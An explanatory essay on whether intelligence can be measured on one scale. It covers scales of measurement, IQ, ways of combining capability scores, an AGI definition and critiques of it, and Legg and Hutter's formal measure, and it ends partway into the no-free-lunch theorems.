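# Intelligence as a single number, and as speed of learning

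## The idea of one scale for all minds

People commonly speak of intelligence as something a mind has more or less of, so that a chimpanzee has more than a mouse and a gifted student has more than an average one. They speak of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in the same way. According to *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), descriptions of progress in the field now rely heavily on the idea that some models are simply "more intelligent" than others. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the underlying assumption the linear model. It places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent, which makes intelligence a scalar, a quantity that one number expresses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the linear model, but many AI researchers work with something like it, though they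 rarely say so explicitly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives a well-known picture of the line in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He begins with the line people imagine, which has the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. He finds this parochial, a result of dealing socially only with other humans. On his own line, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all crowded near the left, and the line continues far past them, so the human range is a small part of the scale.

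The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in thinking that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly exceeds humans in virtually every area. Bostrom also gave the idea a slogan, quoted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED Talk*: "The train doesn't stop at humanville station." *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains that, on this view, AI might cross the narrow human range very quickly.

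### Three claims in one drawing

Yudkowsky's line combines three claims, and someone can accept one and doubt the others. The first is that any two minds are either equally intelligent or one is more intelligent than the other. The second is that distances on the line are meaningful, so the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot really is larger than the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. The third, represented by the long stretch to the right of Einstein, is that a mind can be far more intelligent than any human.

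The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had read about planet-sized computers at the age of twelve, and compared with those, Einstein looks much like anyone else. He defends the spacing by arguing that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by minor genetic tweaks at most. The step from chimpanzee to human, he argues, is a much larger change of design.

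That argument is weaker than it looks. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared organs would put the mouse next to Einstein too. Similarity of design is only one thing the line could measure. The drawing has no unit, and the spacing depends on what is counted. If it is the problems in theoretical physics that each mind can solve, the chimpanzee and the village idiot tie at zero and Einstein is far ahead, about where Hofstadter wanted him. If it is the sentences each can understand, the two humans are close together and the chimpanzee is far behind.

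### What the numbers on a scale can mean

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how one can change their numbers without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Geologists rank minerals by hardness according to which scratches which, and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. On an interval scale, the differences between numbers also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero marks the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat. A ratio scale has a true zero, as length, weight and temperature in kelvins do. The textbook *Introductory Statistics* explains that a person who scores 30 has twice as much of something as a person who scores 15 only on a ratio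 scale.

Yudkowsky's spacing of the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein could be written as the scores 1, 2, 9 and 10, and Hofstadter's as 1, 2, 3 and 100. On an ordinal scale the two sets of scores are equivalent, so the two men had nothing to disagree about unless intelligence has at least an interval scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it has a linear order. Exponential growth also requires a ratio scale, because it means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. Even the weaker claim that this year's gain was larger than last year's requires an interval scale.

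The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is the obvious candidate for such a number. Psychologists give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results, and convert the ranks to scores that form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 130 means that about 98 people in 100 do worse. It does not mean 30 per cent more intelligence than a score of 100, and nobody has shown that the step from 100 to 115 represents the same difference in ability as the step from 130 to 145. Stevens himself seems to have been unsure on this point. A later table of his, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* adapts, lists raw scores as ordinal and puts standard scores, which include IQ, under interval scales with a question mark.

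Some statisticians think the whole scheme does harm. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that designers of statistical software rely on Stevens's types while ignoring decades of criticism and of progress in data analysis. Their objection is about how to analyse data, and a score that consists of a rank still contains no information about distance.

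Because an IQ score is a rank, it also has a ceiling. The computer scientist Julian Togelius notes in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity* (2023) that nobody can score an IQ of 500, however many questions they get right. If psychologists ranked all eight billion people alive, the person at the top would score about 195. To score 500, someone would have to rank first in a population whose size is a number with more than 150 digits. This limit comes from the scoring method and doesn't restrict how intelligent a mind could be.

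The ranking also covers only people, so a mouse has no place in it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that language models already score above the human average on the test, but they deny that this establishes human-level intelligence. In humans, skill at the puzzles in an IQ test may go together with a wider set of abilities, the pattern behind what psychologists call the general factor, but the test cannot show whether the same is true in a machine. IQ therefore supports only a claim about the order of humans on Yudkowsky's line.

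*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) divides researchers into realists, who think that intelligence is one capacity measurable in every system, and pluralists, who think that it is many capacities with no common measure. Its example is the desert ant, which tracks the distance and direction it has travelled and uses them to find its way home across featureless ground. In a forest, where obstacles force detours, an animal that steers by landmarks would do far better. Realists reply that both animals have found approximate solutions to the same abstract problem, planning a path. Pluralists answer that researchers have imposed the "same problem" on two different ways of life. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) traces a similar doubt about a single scale to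 the primatologist Frans de Waal, who thought that kinds of cognition can differ without forming a hierarchy.

Oldenburg and her colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every way of thinking that suits its niche counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one from another. A middle position still ranks animals, but only on particular tasks, such as finding their way across open ground.

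These doubts weaken the claim about growth less than one might expect. Yudkowsky himself, now writing with Nate Soares, answers no in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* But they argue that animal intelligence is not a simple scalar either, and humans still far surpassed chimpanzees, so a similar gap could open between AI systems and humans. *Plenty of Room Above Us* adds that the human level is not special. The slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal helped set it, and neither limits a computer.

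These are decent reasons to think that intelligence can exceed the human level, but they don't show by how much. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky filled the right-hand side of the line with science fiction characters, including Douglas Adams's computer Deep Thought, which deduces the existence of income tax before anyone has connected its data banks. He conceded in the same essay that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

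### What kind of quantity intelligence might be

Togelius approaches the question by comparing intelligence with quantities that people understand better, and each comparison has different consequences for the line.

Yudkowsky's drawing makes sense if intelligence is like mass. The definition of mass refers to no particular organism or machine, any two objects can be compared by mass, and an object can always be heavier. Togelius mentions a parody paper on the impossibility of very large machines, which mocks sceptics of superintelligence by applying their arguments to size. The parody works only if intelligence and mass are the same sort of thing. Togelius doubts that they are, because nobody has found a definition of intelligence that is as clean as that of mass and also fits what people mean by the word.

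Computing speed would be a more modest model for intelligence. The number of instructions a processor carries out per second is well defined, but an instruction on one chip may do more work than an instruction on another. If intelligence works this way, comparisons would be reliable within one design but not between designs, so it might be possible to rank humans against each other but not against language models. Physics would also set an upper limit for each kind of machine. Togelius adds a comparison with speed of travel, which always has a direction, so someone going north is not going south. If intelligence is similar, getting better at one thing can mean getting worse at another.

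If intelligence is like colour, minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. A colour has red, green and blue components, each with its own maximum. Teal is no more of a colour than maroon, though one could say which has more blue. The dominant theory of human intelligence, Cattell–Horn–Carroll, has about ten components, but they are correlated, whereas the components of colour need not be.

Volume is again a single number, because length, width and height multiply into one figure that can grow without limit. But it leaves out shape. A box of 2 by 2 by 2 metres has the same volume as one of 1 by 1 by 8, and a box with no height has no volume however long it is. If intelligence worked like volume, two minds with equal scores could be good at quite different things, and a mind that entirely lacked one component would score zero. Togelius asks what evidence there is that abilities combine this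 way, and offers none.

Finally, he compares intelligence to funniness. Most people agree that some people are funnier than others, so a rough ranking exists, but it varies with the audience. If the best joke someone has heard is a 10, it is also hard to imagine a joke that scores 100. A ranking like this would not support claims about how far apart two minds are, or claims that intelligence can grow without limit.

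Togelius does not choose between the comparisons, and thinks nobody can without a better definition of intelligence. He complains that people arguing about AI often take the comparison with mass for granted.

### Comparing minds by how fast they learn

Yudkowsky's essay also begins to develop a different comparison, in which the better mind is the one that needs less evidence to reach the answer. He writes that Einstein made poor use of the evidence he had and was, relative to what is possible, about as efficient as the US Department of Defense. His standard is a "Bayesian superintelligence", a reasoner that revises its beliefs after each observation by exactly as much as the observation warrants.

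The AI researcher François Chollet made a related idea central in 2019. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that he distinguishes success at particular tasks from the ability to adapt to new ones. Oldenburg and her colleagues describe his test puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, as a measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills.

A clear advantage of learning speed as a measure is that the number of attempts a learner needs is a count with a true zero, so "half as many attempts" makes sense for a mouse, a student or a machine. But the ratio holds only for the task being measured. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that remembers thousands of places where it has stored seeds, might well learn such locations faster than a student, but it would make no progress with algebra.

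Learning fast is different from thinking fast, though the two are easily confused. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares intelligence with baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. Suppose a baker moves to a shop with an unfamiliar oven. Her speed of processing is how long she takes over a loaf she already knows how to make, her level of performance is how good the bread is, and her speed of learning is how few loaves she spoils before the bread comes out right. A baker who works quickly may spoil thirty loaves and one who works slowly only three, and a month later both may be selling equally good bread. One of Bostrom's categories is a "speed superintelligence", which does what a human does, only faster. If it worked like the quick baker but at ten times her pace, it would still spoil thirty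 loaves, and it would still have to wait for the oven.

Suppose the oven's dial has sixteen unlabelled settings, exactly one is right, and bread burns at every setting above it. In learning theory, a hypothesis is a candidate answer, such as "setting 5 is right", and the hypothesis space is the set of all candidates before evidence has ruled any out. The baker starts with sixteen hypotheses. Trying setting 9 leaves her with eight, which are settings 1 to 8 if the loaf burns and settings 9 to 16 if it does not.

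A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely hypotheses, so this loaf gave her one bit. Four such loaves take her from sixteen candidates to eight, four, two and one. Picking out one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ N bits, and log₂ 16 is 4. A less attentive baker with an identical oven gets the same evidence, but he notices only that a loaf is bad and doesn't check whether it burned. His first failure rules out one setting and leaves fifteen of the sixteen, which gives him log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits. With bad luck he will need fifteen loaves.

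The remaining term is the prior, meaning whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing any of its data. Suppose a third baker has worked for years with ovens from the same maker and already knows that the right setting is 7 or 8. She bakes one loaf at 8, and whether it burns tells her which setting is right. Judged by the number of loaves, she would be the fastest learner of the three. Yet she got one bit from her loaf, as much as the attentive baker got from each of hers, and she already had the other three bits from her years of experience.

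A mind can have priors that it did not learn from experience. Yudkowsky expected readers to object that a superintelligence with only a webcam feed would not know how to interpret a flat picture, which is an objection about its prior. Evolution has built much of the relevant knowledge into the eyes and brain of a mouse. A machine that lacks this knowledge must get it from its designers, from earlier training or from the pictures themselves.

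## Adding many abilities into one score

A mind's capability profile is the list of its scores on tests of different abilities. To place a mind on a single scale, those scores have to be combined into one number, and the result depends heavily on the method. The following example uses three hypothetical machines that have each taken tests in algebra, translation and route-finding, each scored out of 100.

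| Machine | Algebra | Translation | Route-finding | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 95 | 92 | 15 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 15 |

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, ranks A above B. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores together and takes the cube root, so a single low score drags the result down. A's geometric mean is the cube root of 90 × 90 × 10, or about 43, which is well below B's. B also ranks higher by the minimum, which counts only the worst score. The right method depends on whether skill at algebra can make up for getting lost, which we can't tell from the test results.

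Someone who uses an average still has to decide how much each test counts. If route-finding makes up a share w of the total, A's average is 90 − 80w, and B's is 60 whatever the weights. A scores higher if route-finding counts for less than 37.5 per cent. A translation agency could reasonably choose a smaller share than that, and a delivery company a larger one. People can also change the weights without noticing. If the examiners had marked route-finding out of 1,000 and added up the points, B would have beaten A by 720 to 280.

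Comparing D with A requires no such decision. D is ahead by 5 points in algebra, 2 in translation and 5 in route-finding, so its average is at least 2 points higher under every set of weights. Its geometric mean and minimum are also higher. One mind dominates another when it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Checking for dominance requires only an ordinal scale for each test, because it compares algebra scores only with other algebra scores. An average requires more, because it lets points on one test offset points on another.

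Neither A nor D dominates B, and B dominates neither of them, so A and D are the only pair whose order everybody must accept. Pairs in which one mind dominates the other become rarer as tests are added. If ten abilities were unrelated, and two minds were equally likely to win on each, the chance of one mind winning on all ten would be 1 in 512. Dominance is much more common when abilities rise and fall together. To rank the remaining pairs, someone has to choose how much weight each test gets. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed weighting tasks by their simplicity, and psychologists derive weights statistically from how people's scores vary together.

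### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. If it were a single dimension, he writes, we should be able to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. But zoologists have many measures for many types of cognition and no common one. Kelly adds that Google's memory already exceeds ours, but nobody calls it a superhuman AI because people do so many other things better.

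The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He has no settled view on whether human intelligence has one dimension or several, but he thinks "smarter" would still have meaning if it had several. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, so they are all better centre fielders than he is, whatever weight each skill gets. Felten also points out that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly were right about everything, since it would only have to outperform people, not resemble them. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, has also argued that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension.

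Kelly is probably right that nobody can fully rank his eight animals, but it does not follow that no two minds can be ranked. He relies on such a comparison himself when he predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". This prediction would make no sense if it were meaningless to say that a machine is better than humans at everything they do.

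Kelly bases the prediction on the claim that every design involves trade-offs. He writes that a general-purpose unit cannot outperform specialised ones, and that after two hundred years of industry no single machine beats an average human at everything he or she does physically. But a general machine would only have to beat people, not the best specialised machine at each task, and human brains are the result of trade-offs too. Trade-offs also limit a design most when its resources are fixed, and engineers can give a computer more hardware and more energy. The comparison with physical machines is some evidence for Kelly's view, though engineers have had little reason to build one machine that can both lift heavy loads and thread needles.

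In most everyday comparisons of intelligence, neither side is better at every ability, but people make them anyway. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander defends the habit with an analogy to physical strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many claims about lifting, boxing, wrestling and grip, which are probably either all true or all false. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no objective answer, because one might win at boxing while the other lifts more. Alexander thinks the same problem arises in comparing the intelligence of Einstein and Beethoven, but not in comparing that of Einstein and a toddler.

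Alexander also explains what would prove him wrong. "Strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength and neither was correlated with winning fights. Likewise, how useful "intelligence" is depends on how closely abilities are correlated. Alexander argues that they are correlated across animals and AI systems as well as across people. He notes that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, beat its predecessors on both the verbal and the mathematical part of the SAT, an American college entrance test. Those two parts are rather similar, though, and both consist of written questions.

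Alexander concedes that humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way. A commenter on the forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* suggests that a chimpanzee would beat even an athletic man at finding a good path through the trees and knowing which branches to avoid. Yet Soares and Yudkowsky see "a clear and qualitative gap" between the two species in *If Anyone Builds It*, and point out that human intelligence, despite all its limitations, put people on the moon.

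These positions are compatible once we consider how much each task counts toward the total. Suppose that humans score 10 on finding a path through the canopy and 90 on every other task, while chimpanzees score 40 in the canopy and 5 on everything else. Chimpanzees then have the higher average only if the canopy task makes up more than about 74 per cent of the total, and hardly anyone would defend such weights. Many claims that one kind of mind is smarter than another make sense if they mean only that it scores higher under all reasonable weights. The problem is that humans decide which weights are reasonable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this with a dolphin that blames people for their poor skills in the dolphin's environment.

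### Strange intelligence and the choice of formula

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be especially hard to rank. They call the human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and contrast it with "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. Even within one area, a strange intelligence may show great insight and also make mistakes that few humans would make. The terms describe only how similar a mind is to ours. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and an AI system is stranger than both because it shares neither our evolution nor our bodily needs.

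Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who writes of "savant systems". Schneider observes that a chatbot would have to become worse at some things before it could match the abilities of a normal human, so AI may never pass through a recognisably human stage as it becomes more capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that when an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, the error alone does not show that AI systems are nowhere near human intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack intelligence. Similarly, high scores on IQ tests alone do not show that language models are close to human intelligence.

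Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue against combining scores at all. Someone could build a Model X from a complete list of task types, a weight for each, a measurement of how a system performs on each, and a formula that combines the results. The formula might even give a low total to any system with a serious gap. But if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they write, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

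Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not construct a Model Y, but the invented machines show that constructing one is easy in some cases. An average and a geometric mean are both reasonable formulas, yet they rank A and B differently. Every formula in which a higher score on a test never lowers the total must rank D and A in the same order, so reversing that order would require changing the list of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the same objection applies to the list as to the weights, because nobody has a non-arbitrary way to divide up everything a mind could do.

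### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

A published score for AI systems shows how much the choice of formula matters in practice. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that is about as broadly capable as a human. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence and adapted tasks from the tests psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth 10 per cent, so a system that reaches the human standard on all ten scores 100 per cent.

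Many of the tasks are easy for people. In one, a shopper takes a can of mouldy crisps to the till, and the system has to judge whether she knows about the mould. In another, the user asks for the name of somebody the system met yesterday. People judge whether a system can do each kind of task, with no automatic marking, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different judges may reach different totals. They scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) as follows.

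| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on three, so it dominates GPT-4, and no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5 also dominates when Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten abilities into 47 parts, scoring higher on 18 and lower on none. This is also some evidence against Kelly's claim about trade-offs, since OpenAI improved a general system in many areas without making it worse in any other area on the list. A different list might include something GPT-4 does better. Hendrycks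 and colleagues mention that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, so a stricter test of speed might have favoured GPT-4.

The totals depend much more on the choice of weights than the order does. Counting only mathematics, reading and writing would give GPT-5 100 per cent, while counting only long-term memory storage would give it zero. Other weights could produce any score in between. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

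The single number has proved more attractive. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) write that the framework suggests "we're already halfway to AGI". Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50 per cent chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. This forecast is clear, but "halfway" is a claim about distance, and the scoring does not ensure that the ten points GPT-5 lacks for memory storage and the ten it has earned for mathematics are equally difficult to gain.

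Hendrycks and colleagues cap the scale at the human standard. A model that reads a thousand times faster than any person gets the same score for reading speed as one that only matches the human standard. The cap prevents superhuman strengths from making up for weaknesses elsewhere, which is sensible in a test for human-level AI. It also means that no machine can score above the human reference of 100. They write that current systems are far smarter than well-educated humans on some specific tasks, but that advantage adds nothing to the systems' total scores.

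Other researchers have selected different abilities, even from the same theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses five domains, one of which combines sensory and motor abilities, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes another taxonomy of the human abilities that an AGI should match.

### Making weak areas count for more

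Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, in which the weakest part limits the power of the whole. But they combine the ten scores by plain averaging, which lets a strong part make up for a weak one. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and replaces the average with a family of formulas called generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

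M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at p = −1 the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest single score. For machine A, with scores of 90, 90 and 10, the result falls from 63.3 to 43.3 to 24.5 and then towards 10. Fourati calculates the score by averaging the results over the whole range of p from −1 to 1.

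He applied this to the ten abilities, using an earlier total of 58 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5's score fell from 58 to 24, and GPT-4's fell from 27 to 7. GPT-5 still ranks higher, as it must because it scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, but it is now only about a quarter of the way to 100 instead of more than halfway. GPT-5 is a very clear example of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model Y.

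The new score also depends on how it handles zeros. GPT-5 gets zero for memory storage, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a floor of one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. A floor of one thousandth would have given about 31, and one billionth about 8. He describes the floor as the smallest competence that a test could detect, but nobody has measured how small that is.

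How the abilities are divided matters even more. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving long-term memories as separate abilities, and GPT-5 scores 0 per cent of the human level on storage and 40 per cent on retrieval. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* lists memory as a single area. If examiners merged only storage and retrieval, a combined score of 20 would replace the zero, and the geometric mean of the resulting nine abilities would be about 55. The plain average would rise only from 58 to 62. Splitting abilities has the opposite effect. When Fourati also applied the geometric mean to the parts of each ability, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 to 19 with the original weights, or to 5 without them.

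In support of his measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24 is close to the 18 per cent that its Pro version reached on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles, and that GPT-4's score of 7 is close to the 6 per cent it reached on a hard test of language reasoning. This is weak evidence, because each comparison involves one model and one test, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do not test whether a system can remember earlier conversations.

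Whether weak areas should count for more depends partly on how well a system's strengths can make up for them in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how engineers compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it huge amounts of text at once, such as a company's entire code, and for its unreliable recall by attaching a search tool. They consider these workarounds brittle and expensive, and doubt that they can support work that builds up over days or weeks. If that is right, plain averaging overstates the model's ability. But because the workarounds do exist, scoring a model only by its weakest ability is too harsh. That method gives GPT-5 a zero, the same score as something with no abilities at all. Fourati agrees that the strictest formulas hide real progress, and says that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence.

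### Testing for dominance over humans

Dominance avoids this arithmetic, but evidence can settle whether a machine dominates humans only after someone has decided which humans and which tasks to include.

The result depends heavily on which humans serve as the comparison. Felten compared professional players only with himself. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish levels of AGI by whether a system beats the median skilled person, the top tenth of skilled people, or everybody. AI Futures, a forecasting group, defines a "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" as one that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. No human could meet that standard, because no human is at once a top mathematician, translator and surgeon.

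The choice of tasks is harder. Alexander jokes that "strength" covers infinitely many questions, including who could lift an alligator faster while standing on one foot in the Ozark Mountains. If the list is open-ended, one task at which people do better refutes the claim of dominance, and no number of wins can prove it. A determined critic will always find such a task, for example guessing what one's own sister is about to say. A fixed list makes the claim easy to test, but people can argue about whether it covers intelligence. A reader replying to Princeton CITP raised this problem, arguing that the component skills of a centre fielder are fairly well known, while those of intelligence may not be.

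Definitions of superintelligence usually require a machine to win at "virtually all" tasks, so it could lose the guessing game about the sister and still qualify. But the number of tasks depends on how people divide them up. Translation is one task, or several thousand if each pair of languages counts separately. Choosing how to divide tasks therefore raises the same problem as choosing weights, though it does little harm when the machine's failures are few and trivial under every sensible division.

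Current systems do not come close to dominating humans, according to Todd's 2026 account. He considers them superhuman at reading text and recalling information, but thinks nearly everyone is better at running a project that lasts longer than about two days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also do badly at piloting a drone, or running a vending machine while someone tries to scam them. Todd was writing about models such as GPT-5.4, and some of his examples may be out of date.

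Examples of this kind go out of date quickly. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* opens with a request to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words, and the model wrote 401. A commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 succeeded at the same task. The post also cited Pokémon as a game that Gemini could not finish, and was later corrected because Gemini had finished it. The post still argues that the gaps between what a model can and cannot do are much sharper than expected, and that one line is a poor way to show them.

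Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages over AI for as long as AI systems and brains have different architectures. That difference is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven, but a much weaker reason to expect its weakest abilities to stay below human level. One reply to the forum post asks how long it will be before AI is incomparably better than human experts at some tasks and merely far better at others. Another commenter expects AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, a single line would show the long-term trend well enough, but would show the years of transition poorly.

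Profiles of successive models would help to decide between these expectations, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 with added tools would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but strongly doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. The public argument has mostly been about individual tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, announced that the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, was "now saturated". An expert quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* replied that the test leaves out many other aspects of AGI, and that "general" probably means there will never be a single test for it.

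## Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence

Every score so far has depended on somebody's choice of tasks and weights. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid both choices by including every task that a computer could set and weighting each task by its simplicity. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then gave each part a mathematical form.

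An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a mouse or a person. An environment is anything that returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the agent's best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a capable agent will notice and change its guess.

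The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments that pay out at most 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it.

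The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that using Occam's razor is part of intelligence. Long programs far outnumber short ones, but the weights sum to no more than 1, so environments with programs beyond some length add very little to the measure, even combined.

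A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. One that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is easy, but it still gets a low weight because K measures the complexity of the whole environment, not just the part that matters for earning reward.

Υ does not depend on how much computing an agent uses, but it does depend on how quickly the agent learns. One of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards the agent whenever it does something different from what it did last time, and each available reward is half the size of the one before. An agent that misses the first three rewards while it works out the rule has lost seven-eighths of the total available.

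### Which agents the formula can rank

Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, would score very low because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight. A crude learner that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation would score higher. A version that also considers its previous action would do better still, since it could discover the rule about alternating. AIXI, a theoretical agent, would score highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

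Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They also don't know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for input from human sense organs, so they suggest people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Nobody has calculated Υ for a human, a mouse or a language model.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent dominates any other when all computable environments count. This holds even for the several comparisons above in which the better agent can exploit every regularity that the worse one can. If two agents behave differently, there is a first situation in which they choose different actions. One environment leads both agents into that situation, then gives the first agent the maximum reward forever and the second nothing. Another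 environment does the opposite. The set of all possible tasks therefore includes tasks that favour any agent over any other, so every ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that every method of searching for a solution performs equally well on average when all tasks count equally. Wolpert proved similar theorems for learning from data.

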